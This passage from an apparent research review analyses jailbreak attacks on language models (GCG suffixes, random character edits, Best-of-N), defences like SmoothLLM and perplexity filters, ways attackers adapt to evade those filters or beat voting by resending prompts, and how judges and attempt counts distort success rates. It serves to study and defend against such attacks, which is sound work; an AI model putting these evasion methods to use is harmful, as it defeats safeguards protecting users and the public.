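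The tests on failed attacks also help with the problem in the comparison by Arditi and colleagues, where the optimised suffix worked and the random ones mostly did not. Across 350 GCG suffixes, those with higher dominance tended to work on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The link persisted when the experimenters measured dominance only on prompts the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model's decision to comply. However, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained.

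Changing dominance also changed success, which is stronger evidence than the correlation. When GCG's loss also rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix, the average share of instructions that a suffix could break changed as follows:

| Model | Plain GCG | GCG with the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

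The increase on Qwen2.5 is within the noise. In the opposite test, the experimenters ranked the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens by attention and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On a set of prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two points.

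Together with the work on the refusal direction, this suggests that a GCG suffix works by taking over the attention of the template tokens, so that less information about the harmful instruction reaches them and the model's refusal signal stays weak. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution, but did not establish how its content relates to the refusal direction. Most of their analysis also concerns Gemma 2 2B.

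### A shared compliance direction

Suffixes optimised for different requests rarely have much text in common, but they may push the model's activity the same way. LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions*, measured this by averaging the model's activity over many prompts with the attack and without it. In each layer $l$, they took the difference

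$$\Delta a^{l} = \bar{a}^{\,l}_{\text{jailbreak}} - \bar{a}^{\,l}_{\text{plain}},$$

and then averaged over layers to get one attack direction.

LeVi and colleagues tracked this direction while GCG ran on HarmBench requests with Llama 2. The direction after 100 steps had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the direction after 500 steps, and directions from later stages were even more alike. The attack also moved further from refusal as the search went on. The researchers conclude that gradient-based attacks converge on a single "compliance direction". They define this direction separately for each attack and set of prompts, so they claim only that one attack pushes different prompts the same way. Different jailbreaks may use different directions, and they cite earlier work that found several.

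The high similarity between steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was measured without a random suffix as a control. Adding any suffix probably shifts the model's activity, and that shift would be part of the attack direction at every step. Suppose the shift has length 3, and optimisation adds a part of length 1 that points in perpendicular directions at steps 100 and 500. The two attack directions could then be (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Subtracting the average shift caused by random suffixes of the same length would isolate the part due to optimisation. But a constant shift can't explain why the attack kept moving away from refusal, so optimisation must also contribute.

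If one direction serves many requests, a suffix that works on one request should be a good starting point for another. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this with random search. LeVi and colleagues store a set of working suffixes and start each new search from the one that gives the lowest loss. On Llama 2, this initial loss predicted how many steps the search needed, with a median rank correlation of 0.74 across requests.

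### Do successful random edits work the same way?

None of these studies examined a model's internals when random suffixes or character edits succeeded. They used random suffixes as examples of strings that mostly fail, so the results show how an optimised suffix differs from a typical random one. A random suffix that succeeds might work the way optimised ones do or in some other way.

Character edits can't work in quite the same way, because deleting letters from a request adds no block of text that could draw attention away from it. If the explanation by Vega and colleagues is right, the edits instead make it harder for a model trained to refuse harmful requests to recognise the harmful words. This could still produce a weak refusal signal, as Wolf and colleagues found for requests split into unusual tokens. Those tokenisations came from a search, so the finding is only indirect evidence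 about random edits.

An added string may also jailbreak a model without dominating its attention. End-of-sequence tokens received much less attention than GCG's tokens in the one attention head that Yu and colleagues examined.

Mistral 7B would be a convenient model for a direct test, because random suffixes work on it fairly often. For each request, one could compare random suffixes that worked with others that failed. The test should use greedy decoding, because with sampling a suffix can succeed by chance in the first few words even when the refusal signal has not weakened.

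Attention would be more informative than the refusal direction alone for testing whether random and optimised suffixes work the same way. Removing the refusal direction is enough to stop most refusals, so successful suffixes would probably show a weaker refusal signal however they worked. If successful random suffixes dominated attention from the template tokens, and blocking that attention restored the refusals, they would look like weak GCG suffixes found by chance. If the model complied while still attending mainly to the request, the two kinds of suffix would be exploiting different weaknesses, and a defence against one might not stop the other.

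## Random noise and filters as defences against optimised suffixes

Random changes to a prompt can undo a jailbreak as well as cause one. A search chooses the tokens of an optimised suffix to work together on the model, so a random edit usually makes the suffix fail. A developer can therefore add noise to incoming prompts. Optimised suffixes also look unlike ordinary text, so a developer can filter them out. Neither defence changes the model's weights, whereas R2D2's adversarial training and circuit breakers do.

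### How easily optimised strings fail

*Talking Nonsense* measured this fragility on 20-token gibberish prompts that GCG had optimised to make Llama 2 and Vicuna output a particular text. Removing or replacing one token made over 70% of the working prompts fail, changing two or more made over 90% fail, and deleting the punctuation made 97% fail. A prompt counted as working only if the model produced the exact target text. These figures probably overstate how fragile jailbreaks are, because a jailbroken reply can change its wording and still be harmful.

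The optimised strings looked about as improbable as random ones. On Llama 2 7B, the average log perplexity was 11.7 for optimised strings, 11.6 for random tokens and 4.1 for natural prompts. The entropy of the optimised strings, which measures how unpredictable their tokens are, was 13.08, between 12.06 for natural prompts and 13.35 for random strings. *Talking Nonsense* concludes that the optimised strings have some hidden order.

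The paper defines its measure as the uncertainty about a token given the one before it, but the figures are too high for that. About 800 prompts of 20 tokens contain some 16,000 pairs of neighbouring tokens. In a sample that small, most tokens have only a few observed successors, which would make the uncertainty far lower. The figures look more like the entropy of single tokens or of pairs. If so, they show only that optimised strings repeat some tokens or pairs more often than random strings do.

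### A vote over noisy copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this fragility into a defence. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a small share of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as compliant or not. If more than half comply, SmoothLLM returns one of the compliant answers, and otherwise it returns one of the others. If the model refuses each noisy copy with probability $\alpha$, the jailbreak gets through with probability

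$$\sum_{j>N/2}\binom{N}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\,\alpha^{N-j},$$

where $j$ is the number of compliant answers. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the noisy copies of some jailbreak, and SmoothLLM uses five copies. The chance of exactly three compliant answers is 5.12%, of four 0.64% and of five 0.03%. The jailbreak therefore gets through 5.8% of the time. The vote strengthens whichever outcome is more common, so it backfires if the model refuses fewer than half of the copies:

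| Share of noisy copies refused | Jailbreak succeeds with one copy | With a vote of 5 | With a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

To estimate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If a prompt has $m$ characters, $m_S$ of them in the suffix, and the noise hits $M$ characters, then

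$$\alpha \approx \sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)} \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

This ignores the small chance that a new character equals the old one. It also corrects an apparent error in the published formula, which has $\binom{M}{i}$ in place of $\binom{m_S}{i}$, so its probabilities don't add up to 1. The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. If such a suffix fails once five of its characters change, altering 5% of the prompt's characters breaks it only 53% of the time, and a vote of ten copies would still let through nearly a third of the attempts. Altering 10% breaks it 99% of the time.

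In the experiments, GCG without any defence succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests with Vicuna 13B and 51% with Llama 2 7B, according to a keyword rule. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and replaced characters at random. It also brought the success rate of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search close to zero. PAIR, which writes ordinary prose, was harder to stop, and its average success rate over four models fell only from 53% to 21%.

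The paper also reports that changing 10% of a suffix's characters, without a vote, can reduce success to below 1%, but its results for two copies contradict this. The two-copy defence fails only if the model complies with both copies, which happened for 13.9% of requests on Vicuna when 10% of the characters were changed. A single noisy copy must therefore succeed for between 13.9% and 37% of requests. Noise greatly weakens the suffix, but the defence also needs the vote.

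### Most copies or just one

Random edits stop jailbreaks here but caused them in the studies by Vega and colleagues and Hughes and colleagues. The main difference is that an attacker needs the model to comply with only one noisy copy of a prompt, while a majority vote lets a harmful answer through only if the model complies with most copies. If the model complies with 20% of noisy copies, an attacker who sends five has a 67% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A majority vote over the same five copies lets a harmful answer through only 5.8% of the time. At a compliance rate of 4%, roughly that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a single random variation, ten copies give the attacker a 34% chance, and the chance that the model complies with most of them is less than one in a million.

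An attacker adds noise to a request that the model refuses, looking for a rare variant that it answers. When a defender adds noise to a prompt that already works as a jailbreak, the model usually refuses the edited version. Both results are consistent with working strings being uncommon and most strings similar to them failing.

An attacker can still get past the vote by resending a prompt. SmoothLLM draws fresh noise for every query, so a prompt with a 5.8% chance of success on each attempt has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts.

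The noise also alters the words of the harmful request, which can weaken refusal. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) saw signs of this in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* when they randomly split a prompt's tokens into smaller ones. This cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 79% to 52% on Vicuna 7B and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco 7B. But the success rate of requests without a suffix rose from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. These increases are small enough to be due to chance, though they agree with the later finding by Geh and colleagues that unusual tokens can weaken refusal.

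### The cost in ordinary performance

SmoothLLM requires the model to answer every noisy copy of a prompt, and the noise also makes harmless questions harder to answer. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence and 62.1% with ten copies and 5% of the characters replaced. Random guessing would score 50%, so the defence removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. When the replaced characters formed one continuous run, the model scored 67.0%.

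Robey and colleagues point out that scores on two other benchmarks stayed close to the undefended ones, but the undefended scores had little room to fall. On OpenBookQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to 23.2%.

They also propose a variant that answers the original prompt after the vote, and report that it matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test. As written, the rule is to answer the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. The model would then give the harmful answer whenever the noise had broken a suffix, so they presumably mean the reverse.

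### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Alon and Kamfonas proposed one in 2023 and found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (reported in Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, *Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026). A long prompt can have a low average perplexity even if it contains a short, improbable suffix, so some filters instead check the prompt in windows of about ten tokens.

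Jain and colleagues set the threshold of their perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request. On five open models, the filter caught at least 99% of prompts with GCG suffixes, and a windowed version caught all of them. But the basic filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed version rejected about 9%. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can trigger false alarms.

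An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that passes it. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

With a weight of $a=0.1$ on perplexity, nearly all the suffixes passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on perplexity, the suffixes stopped working as jailbreaks. The windowed filter seemed hard to evade, at least with the search methods of 2023.

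### Equal limits on fluency and computation

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found evasion much easier. Their threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, requires every attack to pass the same fluency filter. They also count all the computation an attack uses.

Their filter needs no neural network. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram) occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and estimates the probability of a token from the one before it. If $C$ is a count, the perplexity of a window of eight tokens is

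$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{C(w_{n-1})}{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}\right)^{1/7},$$

with a small addition to the counts so that unseen pairs don't cause a division by zero. The filter rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural windows pass.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They adapted each attack by discarding candidates that failed the filter during the search. Average success rates were:

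| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template with random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with the help of a language model, and BEAST adds tokens that are likely under a language model. The 1% for GCG is the mean of the ten published results. The paper's summary row instead lists 9%, which is apparently the sum of those results.

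The filter stops almost all gibberish suffixes from the unchanged attacks, but the adapted attacks recover most of their success. Random search lost the most on Llama 2 7B, where its success rate fell from 82% to 63%, and almost nothing on Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 97% to 96%. Random search also used the hand-written template of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so its lead over GCG doesn't show that random proposals beat gradients. The computation count excludes the work that went into that template.

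Evasion didn't take much more computation either. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, the median computation for adapted random search rose by about half. Against a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity, with an equally lenient threshold, the attack had the same 62% success rate, but its computation rose nearly sevenfold. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter only appears stronger when attackers have limited computation.

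Boreiko and colleagues' results differ from those of Jain and colleagues for at least two reasons. Discarding unsuitable candidates seems to work better than combining perplexity and attack success in one loss, and Boreiko and colleagues' filter has a far more lenient threshold. When they tightened it so that only 95% of natural windows passed, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. But even the lenient filter rejects many requests in some other languages, including 29% of harmful requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

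### Fluent jailbreaks and newer models

Filters offer little protection against attacks that read like normal text. *LatentBreak* (2025) replaces words in the request instead of adding a suffix, and it kept much of its success rate against a windowed filter that reduced GCG's to nearly zero. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found suffixes that pass filters tuned to GCG because their perplexity looks ordinary.

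Pratap and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on six newer open models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources. The perplexity filter never flagged anything. With SmoothLLM, the average success rate rose from 13.3% to 15.2%, and the rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. They attribute the increase on Phi-4 to the noise, but the evidence is weak. In the runs with the perplexity filter, Phi-4's rate was 11% instead of 24% even though the filter blocked nothing, so differences of this size can evidently arise without any effect of the defence.

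Those prompts weren't designed to beat either defence, and adaptive tests of defences that vote over noisy copies are still limited. GCG can't compute gradients through random edits and a vote, so Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM itself than ordinary GCG suffixes did. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a newer defence of this type, used PAIR for its adaptive test because only gradient-free attacks can target the defence directly. A random search that scored each candidate suffix on several noisy copies would be a harder test, since it would favour suffixes that tolerate edits.

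### Would filters catch random perturbations?

Nobody appears to have measured how well filters catch random suffixes. Suffixes of random tokens should be easy to catch, because *Talking Nonsense* found them as improbable as optimised ones. Strings of random keyboard characters would probably trigger a filter too, but they split into short tokens, and some pairs of short tokens are common, so these strings may look less improbable.

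Character edits are harder for a perplexity filter to catch. The heavy scrambling and capitalisation in Best-of-N should raise perplexity a lot, but a short request with two letters deleted resembles an ordinary typo. A filter strict enough to catch it would also reject many harmless messages with typos. LIAR's continuations would mostly pass, since GPT-2 writes them as likely text. A filter that reads only the user's message would miss a space added at the end of the chat template.

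A filter that catches most random edits may only slow an attacker down. If 5% of the edited prompts pass, and they work as often as the rest would, the attacker needs about 20 times as many attempts. But the rejected attempts would make the attacker easier to notice, and Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity filters to help identify malicious users.

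## How the scoring and the number of attempts change the result

How many attempts an attacker needs depends on what counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues show this most clearly in an experiment with no attack at all. They sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. Four ways of scoring the answers gave very different success rates:

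| Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal manual review | About 42% |

The last two figures differ by only four requests out of 50, and a 95% interval around the 50% figure runs from 37% to 63%. The reviewer used personal judgement rather than written criteria, but mostly agreed with the Qwen3 judge on the requests the judge counted as broken. Repetition alone probably broke about half of these requests.

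### Why incoherent answers count as successes

The keyword rule counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, including one that rambles, changes the subject or strings together words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues found such incoherent answers among the 100 samples. If 5% of a model's answers to a request lack a refusal phrase, the chance that at least one of 100 answers lacks one is 99.4%.

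Better judges have the same problem to a lesser degree. When a test keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, it keeps either a harmful answer or the harmless one the judge misread most badly. A judge that mistakes one refusal in 145 for a harmful answer would produce a 50% success rate even if the model had refused every time.

It is unclear from the paper whether the Qwen3 judge scored all 100 answers or only the one that another model had picked as the riskiest. If it scored all of them, it had 100 chances to err. If it scored only one, it may have missed harmful answers among the other 99, in which case the 50% would be too low.

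### StrongREJECT

The instructions for the Qwen3 judge come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that most of the full replies lacked substance or were incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden requests and a scoring method that measures how useful a reply would be to the attacker.

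A judge model first decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$). It then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so they would not count this reply.

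To test the method, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak on the same scale, and treated the median rating as the correct score.

| Judge | Average excess over the human score | Average size of error | Rank correlation with the human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
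| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

The keyword rule overestimated harm by nearly half the range of the scale. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from human raters.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them on Dolphin, a model already trained not to refuse, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most often prevented refusals on ordinary models tended to lower both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's results on harmless exam questions. A keyword rule can detect that a model didn't refuse, but not that its answer got worse.

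A judge that scores single replies accurately can still be unreliable when only the highest of 100 scores counts. StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini gave an average score of 0.039 to replies that people considered harmless. That average is consistent with 1% of them scoring above 0.5, and at that rate 63% of requests that the model always refuses would appear broken after 100 attempts. The instructions also tell the judge to choose the higher rating when in doubt, and repeated attempts amplify any resulting bias. These validation results may not apply to the Qwen3 judge, which is a different model.

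### GCG under three judges

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model, with the same 50 requests. GCG optimised a 20-token suffix for 250 steps and then got one reply per request. The success rates in per cent were:

| Model and input | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain request once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
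| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 34 | 4 | 18 |
| Vicuna 7B, plain request once | 30 | 4 | 24 |
| Vicuna 7B, GCG | 90 | 36 | 34 |
| Qwen3 8B, plain request once | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GCG | 74 | 24 | 28 |

On Vicuna, GCG adds 60 points over a single plain attempt under the keyword rule and only 10 under the Qwen3 judge.

On Llama 2, sending the plain request 100 times beat taking a single reply to each GCG prompt under all three judges, and it took far less computation. According to Beyer and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps of GCG take as much computation as about 12,000 replies. The suffixes still helped, since with one reply each, GCG succeeded on nine of the 50 requests and the plain requests succeeded on none. GCG might well have done better than the plain requests if each of its prompts had also been given 100 replies.

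The strictest judge varied by attack. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies picked for scoring, the model had only translated the request back into English. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded 0% of the time under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge.

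The number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed DeepInception five replies and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which loss mattered more.

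These results come from three small models and 50 requests, without repeated runs. Nobody checked the judges against independent human labels in this setting, and Qwen3 30B also helped build two of the attacks it later scored. The gap between 100% and 50% is too large for these limitations to matter much, but differences of a few requests mean little.

### Any attempt or every attempt

Counting a request as broken if any attempt works is appropriate when the attacker needs only one answer. An attacker who wants a prompt to reuse or share needs it to work nearly every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ attempts succeed is $p^K$. With $p = 0.5$ and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%.

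When Hughes and colleagues sent successful Best-of-N variations to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, the variations worked 46% of the time. If every variation had that success rate, ten repeat attempts in a row would all succeed about 0.04% of the time. Some variations were more reliable than others, so the real figure would be higher.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose counting a jailbreak only if all $k$ verdicts are "harmful". They tested Best-of-N, PAIR and two other attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%, and the largest drop was for Best-of-N on Llama 3.1 70B. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

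These drops measure how consistent the judge is and are weak evidence of whether a jailbreak works repeatedly. The judge produced its repeated verdicts with some randomness, and the drop vanished when the experimenters set its temperature to zero. Under the ten-verdict rule, Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, had a success rate of 32% with the judge at temperature 1 and 86% with it at temperature zero. A judge at temperature zero isn't necessarily more accurate, because it may repeat the same mistakes.

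The size of the experiment is also unclear. The main text describes 10 prompts and the appendix describes 1,000, with five runs per prompt. Nearly all the published figures are multiples of 2 percentage points, which fits 10 prompts and 50 runs in total. A drop of 12 points would then be a difference of six runs.

A second result matters more for random attacks. Monteuuis and colleagues made the attacks keep searching until a prompt received ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of stopping at the first harmful verdict. This raised success under the ten-verdict rule by 12 to 30 points. An attack that stops at its first success often returns a prompt that succeeded or was judged harmful by chance, and an attacker can filter out many of these prompts by making more attempts.

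### When success rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. Jailbreak papers often compare rates that estimate different quantities. The medical equivalent would be comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which no medical researcher would do.

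Their main example is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who also built the classifier used in the experiments above. The paper reported 89% success on Llama 2 13B from changing only the decoding settings, against 31% for GCG. But it sampled 392 replies per request when varying the settings (eight for each of 49 settings), and only one for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also test 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces as it runs.

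They then repeated the experiment on Llama 2 with 49 replies for each setting. The share of single replies that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but gave others a small chance where they had almost none before.

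Scoring two models with the same judge can still give inaccurate results. Suppose each model gives harmful replies half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. For the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The measured success rates are then 60% and 46%, a gap of 14 points between equally safe models.

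The requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked against OpenAI's policy ten requests that an earlier benchmark had classed as forbidden political activities. Only one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

### Why random suffixes lose to plain resending and Best-of-N beats it

In tests at temperature 1, Vega and colleagues found that adding random suffixes did worse than resending the plain request, while Hughes and colleagues found that random variation did much better. The two studies differ in the kind and strength of the changes, the number of attempts, the models, the requests and the scoring, which may help explain why their results appear to conflict.

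The kind of change explains much of the difference between the two studies. Best-of-N changes the characters of the request itself rather than inserting strings, so its closest counterparts in the other study are the character edits. The table shows the gain or loss in percentage points compared with the unchanged request, for five of the models that Vega and colleagues tested at temperature 1. The comparison is fair only if the unchanged request also had 25 attempts, which seems likely.

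| Model | Unchanged request | Random suffix | Deletion, published rule | Deletion, one success enough | Replacement, one success enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.0% | −3.3 | +6.2 | +14.9 | +18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | −11.6 | +4.0 | +13.3 | +13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | −17.1 | −8.7 | −1.1 | −6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.6% | −1.8 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +5.1 |
| Phi 3 Small | 40.0% | −10.0 | +6.7 | +19.6 | +25.1 |

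Suffixes and random prefixes do worse on all five models. Character edits do better on four of the five if one successful attempt is enough. These comparisons are direct because each uses the same model, requests, number of attempts and judge.

The "published rule" column shows a second cause. Vega and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of edit. Deletion needed at least two successes out of 25 and replacement at least three, while the unchanged request and the suffix needed only one. On Llama 3 8B, the stricter rule reduces deletion's lead over resending the unchanged request from 60 requests out of 450 to 18.

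The drawback of the more lenient rule, which requires only one success, is false positives. The human labels put their rate at 17.3% for deletion and 2.4% for unchanged requests. After correction for judge errors, deletion is about 6 points ahead of unchanged requests on Llama 3 8B under the lenient rule and level with them under the published one. The 2.4% may be too low for 25 different replies, however, and a higher rate would increase deletion's lead. Judge error can't explain why suffixes lose, because the judge also wrongly flags suffix replies as successes (12.5%), which should have raised their score.

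The strength of the edits probably matters. In a 60-letter request, Vega and colleagues alter three letters, while Best-of-N capitalises about 36 and scrambles most of the longer words. When Vega and colleagues raised the share of edited characters from 5% to 10%, the gains from character edits tended to grow, while those from inserted strings hardly changed. That test used greedy decoding, so it doesn't show whether stronger edits also do better relative to resending the unchanged request at temperature 1.

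The number of attempts could reverse the result by itself. Take a set of requests in which half are easy and half are hard, and suppose that random edits make the easy ones a little less likely to succeed and the hard ones much more likely:

| Input | Chance per attempt, easy | Chance per attempt, hard | Success after 25 attempts | Success after 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged request | 10% | 0.01% | 46.5% | 52.4% |
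| Random edits | 6% | 0.2% | 41.8% | 81.6% |

In this invented example, the edits do worse at 25 attempts but much better at 500. Chouldechova and colleagues measured the same pattern for temperature. Hughes and colleagues suggest that random edits work in a similar way, by making the model's outputs more varied. In their data, success also rose more steeply with edits than without, so the advantage grew with the number of attempts. They compared the two on the same requests for up to 500 attempts, but only with Best-of-N's edits. Vega and colleagues stopped at 25 attempts, and neither study tried 500 random suffixes.

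The mix of easy and hard requests differs greatly between the two studies. GPT-4o, which appears in both, complied with 34.9% of the unchanged SORRY-Bench requests under greedy decoding, but 500 plain attempts at temperature 1 succeeded on only about 19% of the HarmBench requests. Random edits can add little when the requests are already easy, as Mistral's 91.6% shows. This is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by swapping the two sets of requests.

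The models must also affect the result. Deletion gains 13.3 points on Llama 3 8B but loses 1.1 on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B under the same rule. On GPT-4o, Vega and colleagues report gains of 9.3 points for deletion and 3.8 for suffixes, but only under greedy decoding. We therefore can't say exactly how much each factor contributes to the difference between the two papers. There is direct evidence that the kind of edit and the unequal thresholds contribute. The results of Hughes and colleagues suggest that more attempts favour random edits, while the role of the requests remains a good guess.

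### A design for a fair test

The studies discussed so far each lack at least one comparison needed to separate chance, added text and optimisation. One experiment could include them all. It would use the 313 StrongREJECT requests, because Souly and colleagues checked that leading models refused them and that a person could verify the answers. The experimenters would first run GCG on 100 other requests to get 100 suffixes of 20 tokens. At the 15 minutes per suffix that Beetham and colleagues report, this takes about 25 hours per model. Every test request then gets 100 attempts under each of five conditions:

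| Condition | What the model receives on attempt $j$ |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The request |
| Character edits | The request with new random edits |
| Random suffix | The request and a string of 20 random tokens |
| Shuffled suffix | The request and GCG suffix $j$ with its tokens in random order |
| Optimised suffix | The request and GCG suffix $j$ |

Comparing the random suffix with the unchanged request measures the effect of adding any gibberish. Comparing the shuffled suffix with the random one shows whether the choice of tokens matters, and comparing the optimised suffix with the shuffled one shows whether their order matters. Nobody uses the test requests to pick the best suffix, so the optimised condition gets no hidden extra attempts. The results should include the amount of computation used in the search, because an attacker would have to do that computation too.

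All conditions need the same system prompt and decoding settings. In tests by Vega and colleagues, adding a safety-focused system prompt lowered Llama 3 8B's compliance with unchanged requests from 23.6% to 9.1%, so a mismatch in system prompts could affect compliance more than the suffixes do. The experiment should run at temperatures 0 and 1 and generate 100 replies to the unchanged request at each. Even at temperature 0, Monteuuis and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's repeated answers to harmless prompts matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

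Each run should continue through all 100 attempts, even after one succeeds. The experimenters can then use the stored replies to calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts, without the bias in the Best-of-N estimates, and to report how many requests succeed every time. Testing a set of harmless requests under the same five conditions would show whether a suffix makes the model refuse everything, as R2D2 did, or makes its answers worse.

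One judge model at temperature zero scores all the replies in random order, with the same threshold for every condition. The experimenters give it the original request and the reply, but not the edited prompt, after removing any part of a suffix that the reply repeats. People who don't know which condition a reply came from then label a sample from each condition. The sample should include apparent refusals and the highest-scoring reply for many of the requests, because the errors of best-of-100 scoring are concentrated in the highest-scoring replies.

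The intervals have to treat each request as one observation, since 100 replies to the same request are not 100 independent tests. Let $a_i$ be 1 if any attempt at request $i$ succeeded under one condition and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ be the same for another condition. The difference in success rates and its standard error are

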